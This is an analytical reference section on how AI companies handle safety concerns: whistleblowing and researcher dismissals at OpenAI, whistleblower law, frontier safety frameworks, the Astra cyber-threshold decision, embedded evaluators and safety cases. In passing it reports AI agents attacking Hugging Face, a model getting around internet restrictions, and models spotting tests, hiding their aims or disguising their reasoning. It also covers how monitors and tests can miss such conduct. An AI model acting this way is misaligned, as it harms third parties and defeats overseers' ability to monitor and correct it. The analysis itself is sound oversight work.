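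Without a sample size or recruitment method, readers can't tell whether the respondents build frontier models or add chatbots to shopping sites. The question also covers accuracy and capability, so it counts someone who once failed to correct an inflated sales claim. Even if the figures are accurate, they may describe something milder than a culture of silence. If silences fell at random among workers, an average of about 1.7 per person would leave 18% with none and 51% with more than one, close to what Movchan reported. Someone who had raised twenty concerns and withheld two would be among the 82% who had stayed silent at least once, though one of those two concerns could have been important.

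HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work* describes a poll by Writer, a company that sells AI software to businesses, in which three in ten employees did not feel safe reporting harmful or unethical AI behaviour internally. The respondents use AI at work but do not build it. The figure is much lower than Movchan's, which counts people who have ever kept quiet rather than those who feel unsafe now.

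Interviews with employees of the leading companies go back to at least 2024. Gladstone AI, a company that wrote a report on AI risks for the US State Department, spoke to more than 200 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* quotes Gladstone's chief executive, Jeremie Harris, on why many of the worried employees had not gone public. They expected to lose their influence over later decisions if they did. This reason has some merit, because a researcher who keeps that influence can object to the next model as well. But the same reasoning applies to every later model, so a person could follow it for years and never object to anything.

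Gladstone's evidence is now old, and the report does not name the speakers or their employers. The total of 200 also does not show how many were laboratory staff or how many of those staff were worried.

More recently, the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that campaigns for better protection of AI employees, has quoted a few insiders. One found it uncomfortable even to ask about the company's whistleblowing procedure. Another expected a formal report to bring subtle, indirect consequences rather than dismissal. Such consequences would be hard to prove or for any law to prevent. But AIWI selected these remarks to support a campaign, and a few anonymous comments can't show how common the fear is.

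A survey by AIWI could do better. It is open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and asks what concerns they could raise, what stops them and how their companies evaluate concerns. Coventry University's ethics board approved it, and AIWI promises to publish a report. To keep out impostors, the survey asks about details that only employees of these companies would know. People with a grievance will still be more likely to respond, and respondents don't have to name their employer, so the results may not show whether silence is concentrated at one company or spread across all six.

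Some AI employees voice their concerns publicly. In September 2026 Mikita Balesni, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, posted that AI was more than 10% likely to kill everyone, and his colleague Tomek Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and glad that he could say so. Another colleague, Jasmine Wang, wrote that she and 1,385 others had signed a petition for the US government to pace AI development. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes her guess that this was about 8–10% of the staff of frontier AI companies. It may be easier to say in public that AI could end the world than to say in a meeting that an upcoming release isn't ready, because the public statement doesn't blame anyone in the room.

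### Shares, contracts and reputation

AI companies pay much of a researcher's salary in shares that vest, or become the employee's property, gradually over several years. Someone who leaves early loses the unvested shares. Most OpenAI employees work "at will", so the company can generally dismiss them without giving a reason. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that a dismissal could cost them large future payouts.

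Suppose an engineer has $2 million in unvested shares and thinks that raising a concern carries a 5% risk of dismissal. Speaking up would cost the engineer $100,000 on average, while nearly all the benefit would go to other people if the concern is justified. That might not stop someone who is sure of a disaster, but most early warnings are doubts, and $100,000 is a lot to pay for mentioning one.

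Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements with broad secrecy and non-disparagement terms, and those who refused risked losing their vested equity, which they already owned. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that the terms would have barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for life, even if they relied only on public facts. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reported at the time that Kokotajlo said he had given up equity so that he could criticise the company.

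When the terms became public, OpenAI apologised and promised to leave them out of future contracts. Employees' lawyers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, that OpenAI's secrecy agreements broke securities rules. Critics said in July 2024 that the agreements appeared to require staff to get permission before going to a regulator, but OpenAI denied ever intending this. It published its whistleblowing policy that October.

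The apology concerned only one company's agreements. LawAI notes that American law still lets employers demand broad secrecy agreements in most situations. A court may refuse to enforce such an agreement against a genuine whistleblower, but an employee can't know in advance whether it will, and few people would risk their savings on it.

Concern about reputation is harder to measure than a financial stake. A researcher may worry about what a future employer will think, or about how a colleague who spent six months on a model will react to hearing that its release should be delayed. The same worry can lead a manager to soften a concern before passing it on, even when nobody's shares are at risk.

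### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Employees learn the consequences of speaking up by watching what happens to others. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Wang, who all worked on monitoring its models. Korbak had also been the main technical contact for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, during its investigation of the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

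Before the dismissals, the three had been raising concerns inside OpenAI about new model designs. Current models write out their reasoning in words before they answer, and researchers read this text to catch misbehaviour. The three feared that some new designs would make models more capable but harder to understand or control, according to the Wall Street Journal's account, carried in Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

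In September, an article appeared about Astra, a new OpenAI model whose design reportedly made its reasoning less visible. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak and began looking for the source. The company's security team asked three safety researchers to unlock their personal phones. It suspected them of passing details of OpenAI's designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, and found that some of them had used disappearing messages in their chats with him. About a week later, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and fired them.

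OpenAI first said that the three researchers it had fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. After the researchers published their letter, OpenAI added that its investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what they had disclosed. NDTV's *OpenAI Denies Firing Researchers Over AI Safety Warnings* also quotes the company's claim that it does not dismiss employees for raising concerns.

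The researchers reject this. Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that he was fired for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He says talking to METR was his job, and he believes he was really fired for his warnings about monitoring. Balesni denied leaking intellectual property (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). In their letter, the researchers say he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it (Global News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

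OpenAI has not said publicly what information it thinks the three shared or which rule forbade sharing it. Nobody has shown that any of them was the source of the September article. It is also unclear whether OpenAI would have dismissed a less outspoken employee for the same conduct. This matters most for a claim of retaliation, because dismissing a critic for a real breach can still be retaliation if the company would have overlooked the same breach by someone else.

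The fact that all three were outspoken is weak evidence of retaliation. If about a tenth of employees spoke as openly as they did, three people picked at random would all be outspoken only one time in a thousand, but OpenAI did not pick at random. A search for leaks to outside safety groups naturally leads to people whose job is to talk to those groups, and those people also tend to be worried about AI. Disappearing messages are weak evidence too, since privacy-minded people use them for everyday messages as well as for secrets.

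In an earlier case, in April 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks. Both had worked on the team for controlling future AI systems much smarter than people. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported at the time that it was unclear what they had allegedly leaked. Aschenbrenner later said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. The similarity between the cases makes it easier to believe that OpenAI is strict about leaks, and also that its safety staff suffer from that strictness more often than others, but it doesn't show which of the two OpenAI intended.

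The dismissals can discourage other employees whatever the real reason was. Researchers who know only that three colleagues lost their jobs after talking to METR or Greenblatt can't tell which messages broke the rules, so they may stop talking to outsiders altogether, even when their job requires it. OpenAI may have legal or privacy reasons for saying so little, but the lack of detail makes this reaction more likely.

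The three also feared that OpenAI would use the affair to end its work with outside evaluators. The four agreements it signed in November suggest that it has not. The underlying conflict over secrets remains, though. Anthropic has agreed to give METR staff "employee-like access" but has told its own employees not to share model architectures, which it considers likely to leak. A researcher worried about a new architecture would find it hard to explain that concern to METR without revealing details of the architecture.

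### Policies and laws that protect people who speak

In June 2024, current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop using contracts to prevent criticism about risks and to support a culture of open criticism. They also asked for a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent body, and asked companies not to punish employees who went public if this failed. NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry* quotes the signatories' view that companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" and that special corporate governance arrangements would not be enough to change this.

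OpenAI was the first large AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy, and Anthropic was about to follow in late 2025. Transformer found OpenAI's policy general, with few specific guarantees. It also objected that reports went through the legal team, which would have to defend the company if a report led to a lawsuit. A company lawyer may investigate thoroughly because a hidden problem is a legal risk, but an employee could reasonably wonder whether the lawyer would protect them or the company.

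Anonymous channels help most when many people could have sent the report. If only seven people have seen a test log, a manager who reads an anonymous complaint about it has only seven people to suspect, and may remember which of them recently asked questions about the test. A company could reduce this problem by showing alarming results to more people, but that would make leaks more likely.

California's main whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, forbids employers from punishing staff for reporting a violation of any law or regulation, either to the government or inside the company. LawAI considers the law quite strong but points out a large gap. If tests show that a model can give very effective help to someone who wants to build a biological weapon, and the company releases it anyway without breaking any law, section 1102.5 does not protect an employee who reports the release.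 Illinois has a broader law, which protects staff who believe in good faith that their employer's activity poses a "substantial and specific danger" to health or safety.

California filled some of the gap in September 2025, when its governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It was the first US state law specifically protecting AI whistleblowers. It defines employees more narrowly than SB 1047, a bill the governor had vetoed a year earlier, and sets a higher bar for which disclosures it protects. The narrower definition could matter a good deal, because the first person to notice a problem may be an engineer outside the safety team.

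The European Union's 2019 Whistleblowing Directive protects people who report breaches of EU law. The EU's AI Act added protections for people who work with AI companies, and in late 2025 the EU opened a secure reporting tool for them. In the US, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with some bipartisan support, but by the end of that year it had not passed and seemed unlikely to pass soon. Members of Congress can also write to a company, which may embarrass it but can't compel it to act. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats asked Sam Altman in a letter to protect OpenAI's whistleblowers and keep the company's pause on its models until independent oversight exists.

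Most of these laws would give little protection to an employee in Korbak's position. Section 1102.5 covers reports to the government or within the company, but not reports to an outside evaluator such as METR. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act lets people reveal a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Companies have a fair reason to want this limit. If the law protected every disclosure about a frontier model, a competitor could learn a company's secrets by hiring one engineer, and a public warning might teach someone how to misuse the model. Still, outside evaluators are now among the people best able to judge a technical concern, and whistleblower law mostly doesn't protect reports to them.

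### How much protection might help

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) try to learn from whistleblowing in other industries. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of well-known whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a whistleblower support group. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. The researchers spent one and a half to three hours on each, filling in 58 fields from interviews and press reports.

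Employers or others retaliated against 57–67% of the whistleblowers. The range reflects cases where the record is unclear. Reporting harmed the careers of 43–57% and helped those of 17–30%. At least four people received death threats.

These figures are a poor guide to an AI researcher's odds of being punished for raising a concern. With only thirty cases, even a perfect sample would give a margin of error from roughly 40% to 75% for the lower estimate of retaliation. More importantly, these are famous cases, and retaliation helps make a case famous. Wikipedia's list would not include an engineer who told a manager about a faulty test and was thanked for it. Beri and Baker also acknowledge that they covered only people who reported successfully, which leaves out everyone who gave up or never spoke up.

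The dataset is more useful for identifying what a protective law would have to overcome. Fear of retaliation discouraged 43–83% of the whistleblowers, doubt that anyone would act on the report discouraged 40–83%, and social consequences, such as disapproval from colleagues, discouraged 47–77%. The ranges are wide because motives were often missing from the sources, but the three obstacles look about equally common. A ban on retaliation mainly addresses the first. It can get a researcher's job back, but it can't make a manager take a warning seriously or restore good relations with colleagues. The social consequences may be especially severe in AI, a small field where people often know each other.

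The cases can't show how well legal protection works, because the study did not compare protected employees with similar unprotected ones. There is better evidence for paying people who report. Beri and Baker cite a review of experiments in which rewards made people more likely to report wrongdoing, and they recommend that an AI whistleblower office pay a share of any fine, as the SEC does at 10–30%. An engineer who gave up $2 million in shares would need a fine of about $7 million at the 30% rate, or $20 million at 10%, to break even. An award is also far from certain. In the 2024 financial year the SEC received about 24,980 tips and rewarded 47 people, though many of the tips were useless. And there is no fine to share if the company has broken no law, the situation existing protection covers worst.

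At least 87% of the whistleblowers seem to have acted partly for moral reasons, and few could expect a reward, so money can't fully explain why they came forward. Half first reported the problem inside their organisation, but at least 83% eventually went outside it, many probably because nobody inside had acted.

AIWI wants companies to publish how many internal reports they receive and what happens to them. By late 2025 OpenAI had published its reporting policy but had not committed to releasing these figures. Compiling them would take little work. If they showed, for example, that fifteen of last year's forty reports had changed a decision, an employee would have some reason to file another. If none had, the employee would know to try another route.

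## How a safety finding reaches the person who decides

Researchers can keep a doubt to themselves, but the result of a required safety test has to be reported. The leading AI companies have safety frameworks, which are published rules on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they must do when they find them. Under these rules, someone summarises the test results, someone advises the chief executive, and sometimes someone can overrule the chief executive's decision.

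### From test to chief executive at OpenAI

OpenAI's route is the easiest to follow because its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) assigns most of the steps to named bodies. The framework covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. It addresses harms that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it significantly increases an existing danger of that size, and the "Critical" threshold if it creates a new kind of danger.

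Suppose a tester at OpenAI finds that a new model is good at breaking into computers. The tester probably works under the head of preparedness, whose job is to lead the framework's technical strategy and execution, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025). The finding goes into a Capabilities Report, along with scores from automated tests and notes on how to interpret them. For each test, OpenAI has already set a score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold.

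The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or it can ask for slower and more expensive tests, such as having human experts try to misuse the model. If the model has crossed it, the group also needs a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protections against each, how well they work and how much risk remains. The group then recommends releasing the model, testing the safeguards further or changing the conditions of release. It must try to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

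The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision. That person can reject the group's advice or decide without waiting for it, because under the framework the group cannot "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand information from management, and the board can reverse a decision.

The chief executive or their designate also appoints the group's members, for one year at a time, and its chair. Everyone in the group therefore depends on the person whose plans they may have to obstruct to keep their position. A chief executive who wants honest advice may well appoint blunt people, but the rules don't protect the company against one who prefers agreeable people.

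Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with some limits for highly sensitive information. A researcher can use this summary to check whether a finding was passed on. The public gets less information. For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish the scope and results of its tests, its reasons for releasing the model and, above the High threshold, information about the safeguards, all subject to redaction. It does not promise to publish the group's recommendation, so outsiders might never find out if the chief executive overruled it.

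In May 2026, OpenAI added a second rulebook, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, mainly to meet the requirements of California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI (2026) said the older framework remains the foundation of its approach. The new framework's threshold for harm is much lower, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It also commits the company to recording why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. This is useful because someone reading the record a year later can check whether those conditions have occurred.

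In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework*. It has since published more about its practices, including *Managing frontier AI risk*, a November post on how it protects models during research, internal use and public release. But the April 2025 version still appears to be the latest public edition of the framework.

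### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic released the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and last updated its page on the policy in May 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Under the third version, the company publishes Risk Reports. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, these reports overlap with system cards but must also assess the overall risk and give the company's reasons for continuing with development and release.

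A Risk Report must also give the marginal risk, which is roughly how much Anthropic adds to the danger that other companies' models would create anyway. Suppose the chance of a serious AI-assisted attack next year is 3% if Anthropic releases a model and 2.5% if it doesn't. The overall risk is 3% and the marginal risk is 0.5 percentage points. If the company's decision to proceed rests partly on the marginal risk, it must get approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees that helps choose the board.

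Anthropic's requirement that the board approve any release justified by marginal risk is, at least on paper, a stronger check than OpenAI's board has. OpenAI's board can reverse a bad decision, but only if it notices and acts, so the release goes ahead if the board is busy or badly informed. A release that needs approval can't go ahead until the board gives it. However, Anthropic's requirement depends on how management argues its case. An executive who claims that the overall risk is low doesn't trigger it, which gives management a reason to prefer that claim.

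The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also committed the company to having a Responsible Scaling Officer, a senior person responsible for making sure the company follows the policy. This gives researchers an obvious person to go to, but an officer who reports to the chief executive has much the same problem as OpenAI's advisory group.

Google DeepMind relies on committees. Its 2025 plan required "appropriate corporate governance bodies" to review and approve the response when a model reached an alert threshold. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes the plan's examples: two councils inside Google DeepMind, one for the safety of very advanced AI and one for responsibility in general, "and/or" a Google council on trust and compliance. From this wording, an outsider can't tell which council makes the final decision or what happens if two disagree.

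These arrangements are still firmer than the early ones. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an older comparison of three companies, found that all three had set conditions for halting development but had said only that they intended to explore oversight by boards or third parties. Meta and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) have since joined OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia in pledging to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Their executives signed the pledge at the White House in September 2026, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

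### What a yes-or-no answer leaves out

At every one of these companies, someone eventually has to turn messy results into an answer to a simple question, such as whether the model has crossed a threshold. Suppose a model solves 23 of 50 hacking tasks, and the company has set the warning score at 25. Testers who had no prior opinion about the model should conclude that there is about a 29% chance it would solve more than half of all such tasks. An executive who is told only that the model scored below the threshold would not know how likely this is.

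Under the rule at the beginning of this reference, a company should go ahead if *B* > *p* × *L*. Suppose the harm from releasing a model that really is above the threshold, without extra safeguards, would be 20 times the benefit of the release. Then the company should hold the model back whenever the probability that it is above the threshold exceeds 5%. That probability is just under 5% for a model that solves 19 tasks and about 8% for one that solves 20, so the warning score should be 20 rather than 25.

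According to its newer rulebook, OpenAI has sometimes treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. OpenAI also estimates the probability and severity of harm for several kinds of risk, but its published tiers don't set a highest acceptable probability. A cautious adviser could therefore say that the company can't rule out a 2% chance, while a more relaxed one could treat a 20% chance as close enough to ruled out.

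Both rulebooks also allow "holistic judgment" about whether a model has crossed a threshold. This is sensible when a faulty test, such as one with a broken scoring program, would otherwise stop a release. But it also lets a committee explain away a result it dislikes, and the two cases look the same from outside.

Some thresholds give an answer too late. One of OpenAI's two definitions of Critical self-improvement is that a model speeds up AI research so much that a new generation takes about four weeks, a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. A company that waited three months to be sure would have built about three more generations by then. (The other definition, an AI agent that does research better than any human scientist, should give an earlier warning, but it leaves more room for argument.)

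The tests are also weaker evidence than a reader might assume from a single score. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to generalize results beyond the settings researchers tested. OpenAI treats the result of any one round of capability testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find ways to get better performance from it.

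Another problem with behavioural tests is that capable models sometimes recognise a test and adjust. In December 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that passing fixed safety tests does not guarantee good behaviour in use (РБК-Україна, *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ*, 2026). But it also found that models which reasoned more about how they would be judged heeded warnings more often in real work than in similar test cases. Tests can therefore overstate or understate the danger, so an executive who doubts an alarming result could be right, as could a researcher who doubts a reassuring one.

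### Who sets the date and the test

A company can follow every step of its procedure and still leave too little time for the tests. OpenAI's executives cited the release schedule when two employees complained about monitoring. OpenAI's framework sets no minimum number of days for testing. According to the framework, the company relies on automated tests partly because it now releases models more often, and it periodically checks those tests with slower studies.

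When training overruns but the launch date doesn't move, testers have less time. Suppose they need 20 days on average to find a certain flaw, with the same chance of finding it each day. With 14 days of testing, they have about a 50% chance of finding it before launch. If training finishes a week late, they have seven days and about a 30% chance. A report of "no flaw found" looks equally reassuring to the executive in both cases unless it states how long the testers had.

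Who chooses the test also matters. OpenAI's own staff pick the warning scores, and its Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models, which describe how a harm could come about. There is a good reason for this, since the people who know most about a model can often design the best test for it. But if three reasonable tests each have an independent 30% chance of missing a dangerous ability, a company that requires a clean result on all three will miss the ability 2.7% of the time. A company that runs all three and reports only a clean result will miss it about 66% of the time. This can happen without anyone falsifying results, because a manager can usually think of something wrong with the tests that went badly.

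The same difficulty has come up in OpenAI's plan for the whole industry. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive and president proposed common limits on how far AI systems may surpass human abilities, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before crossing each limit. They suggested locating the limits with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, along with other tests. A perplexity of 10 means that the model on average narrows the next word down to the equivalent of ten equally likely choices, and better models score lower.

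OpenAI voluntarily published the history of its own models' perplexity. But InfoCom points out in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) that the numbers come from the company's internal code and outsiders cannot verify them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the figures are hard to compare between companies and do not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore make its model considerably more capable without getting closer to a limit defined by perplexity alone.

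### How OpenAI decided about Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that its model Astra might have reached Critical, the highest threshold for cybersecurity capabilities. Astra did well enough in early tests that the company could not rule this out, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model reaches this threshold if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help.

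OpenAI's published rule for a Critical model was to halt further development until the company had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In April 2025 the framework detailed safeguards only for High models, and OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document before any of its models became Critical.

In August OpenAI stressed that it had not classified Astra as Critical. It paused the work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and let the rest continue. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, 2026). On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the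 model did meet the Critical threshold and described the safeguards OpenAI considered necessary. OpenAI released Astra the same month.

OpenAI deserves some credit for acting on an uncertain result 25 days before it had a firm answer, even though this meant a real sacrifice. Still, it made only a partial pause in response to a possible "Critical" rating. Under its published rule, a firm "Critical" rating would have required a full halt unless the new controls already met a Critical standard, and OpenAI was also the judge of that. Some improvising was probably unavoidable, because it is hard to write detailed safeguards for an ability that no model has yet. But it meant that OpenAI was setting the standard for Critical models while it had a commercial interest in one particular model passing.

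It is unclear what the researchers who ran the tests thought of this. If the Safety Advisory Group had recommended a longer halt, OpenAI would not have had to disclose it.

### Evaluators who work inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei pledged to bring outside evaluators into Anthropic, and Altman promised to do the same at OpenAI. Evaluators who work on site can in principle see the raw results before anyone summarises them, so this arrangement fairly directly addresses the loss of information in summaries.

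Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to report key findings "without editorial control". But on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict editorial control, according to two unnamed people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The companies were worried that evaluators would pass secrets to competitors. Anthropic replied that this description did not fit all of its discussions, and OpenAI said that it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

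Ten days later, six METR employees started work at Anthropic. They have company equipment and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. They can't see customer data, confidential exchanges with lawyers or, in most cases, model architectures. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require METR to black out passages in a few narrow categories that it set in advance. METR can say publicly if it considers the redactions excessive.

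OpenAI's agreements of 16 November cover Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports, which will also cover questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask for cuts to protect confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access, because OpenAI bases each evaluator's access on what a particular assessment needs.

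This difference in access could matter a lot, because METR at Anthropic can look at most things unless a rule excludes them, so it might find a problem that nobody had thought of. An evaluator who receives materials for a stated purpose has to know what to ask for. But a narrow assignment is easier to finish, and a team of six with broad access has a great deal to read. Apollo's whole assessment amounts to two years of one person's work. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs predicts in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that a team of six at Anthropic would spend most of its capacity just keeping up. His firm sells security services, so he has an interest in saying that companies need more checking, but the amount of reading relative to the size of the team supports his prediction.

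The evaluators also depend on the companies for access, and some depend on them for money. Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic pays for that work directly and already ran a joint business group with Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's own requirements include financial and operational independence. It has three levels of access for its partners and may not hold them all to the same standard. Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by evaluators it has not worked with before.

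Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that an AI company can decline to invite an evaluator back, while a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. An evaluator who wants to return therefore has a reason to be lenient. A non-profit evaluator also cannot easily find work with a competing company, because only a few companies build frontier models. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, who thinks the field needs "a viable business model".

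Some evidence suggests that outside evaluators can find and publish embarrassing facts about AI companies. METR and Redwood Research documented how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and METR then began to investigate Anthropic's incidents. Both investigations started after the harm had occurred. It is too early to tell whether evaluators inside a company will change a decision before a release.

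Legally required audits would reduce this dependence, since a company could not avoid one by falling out with its auditor. The White House pledge is voluntary, and OpenAI's framework provides for outside testing if the company thinks a release warrants it and a suitable tester is available. A law that set how often audits happen and who appoints the auditor would remove both conditions. It would not improve the tests, though. Anka Reuel, who researches AI evaluations at Stanford University, told NPR that people have not yet worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively.

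### Safety cases

A safety case requires a company to produce a good argument that its system is safe enough before it can go ahead, whereas under a threshold system the company tests a model and goes ahead if nothing alarming turns up. Companies in other safety-critical industries have long had to write safety cases, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use them for decisions about both development and release.

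On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines that call for manual checks of training data, tamper-proof records of what AI agents do, and a monitor that can pause a run automatically. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. OpenAI describes safety cases as an "aspirational north star" because new abilities appear unpredictably, which makes it difficult to be as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power (The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*). According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, by November OpenAI was introducing a process that requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, and it accepted that this would slow its releases.

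An honest safety case helps an executive by showing which claims its conclusion depends on. For example, Apollo's assignment at OpenAI is to assess whether a model might covertly work against its developers. It will check four claims: that training did not reward such behaviour, that tough tests do not bring it out, that the model has not attempted it during internal use, and that the model's reasoning would reveal it.

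Suppose each claim has a 10% chance of being false. If the argument needs all four of them, it fails with a probability of

1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%

If a safety case makes four claims, each with 90% confidence, and any one of them would be enough to prevent harm, the chance that all four are wrong is 0.1⁴, or 0.01%, provided they fail independently. An executive who hears only the four confidence levels can't tell whether the risk is really that low. Independence is also doubtful, because a model that was good at hiding its aims would behave well in the tests, leave no trace in internal use and disguise its reasoning. The evidence for three of the claims could therefore be misleading at the same time.

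Safety cases can also become a formality. The people who write them usually want the project to go ahead, and a long document of test results may impress a committee more than it should. A company could have a separate team look for flaws in the safety case before the decision, and Apollo will do part of this at OpenAI. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi is not sure that OpenAI's plan would be enough even if fully carried out, but considers it far better than what came before.

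### The cost of stricter checks

OpenAI's new monitoring increases the computing power used by the monitored models by an estimated 20%, and its stricter security has caused significant costs and delays to research. After another model got around its internet restrictions on 20 September 2026, the company stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, had warned in August that staff could not proceed with their work until it met the new requirements, for "as long as it takes to get there" (Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*).

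OpenAI has an interest in stressing how much its September pause set it back, because it cites the competitive damage as a reason for common standards that would also bind its rivals. But the engineering work and the idle projects were real, and the delay also affected safety researchers, who use the same computers. OpenAI gave their projects priority when it moved work to the more secure systems.

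Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, which could spread the burden more evenly. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's proposal for industry-wide limits doesn't specify who would enforce them or what role governments would have. Even without enforcement, a shared standard would help a researcher a little, because "we don't meet the standard" is easier to say in a meeting than "I'm worried".

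### A safety team that can stop work

OpenAI lets staff stop some activity without asking the chief executive. When its monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the alert goes to the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, according to Help Net Security. OpenAI has also built a "Control Room" that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

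The 30-minute rule avoids several of the losses described above because nobody has to summarise the finding for a committee or prove that the danger is real. If the staff are unsure, the work stops. This is practical because a pause of a few hours does little harm and the staff can easily undo it.

The Safety Advisory Group cannot stop a release, however, and there is a reasonable argument for leaving it that way. A chief executive answers for the whole decision, including customers who lose a useful product, employees whose jobs depend on revenue, and possibly the harm from leaving the market to a less careful competitor. A safety office would be blamed for an accident but get no credit for a good product. It would therefore prefer to block the model in the earlier example, even if everybody accepted the executive's figure of 0.5% and the company should release it.

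The argument justifies giving the chief executive the final decision, but it doesn't justify keeping that decision private. A company could let the safety office halt a release and let the chief executive lift the halt, but only after both had given the board their reasons in writing. The chief executive would still be accountable for the whole decision, and the board would not have to discover a disagreement by itself. This would work only if the head of the safety office could disagree without losing the job, so the board, not the chief executive, would have to appoint that person.

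## Why managers and specialists judge the same risk differently

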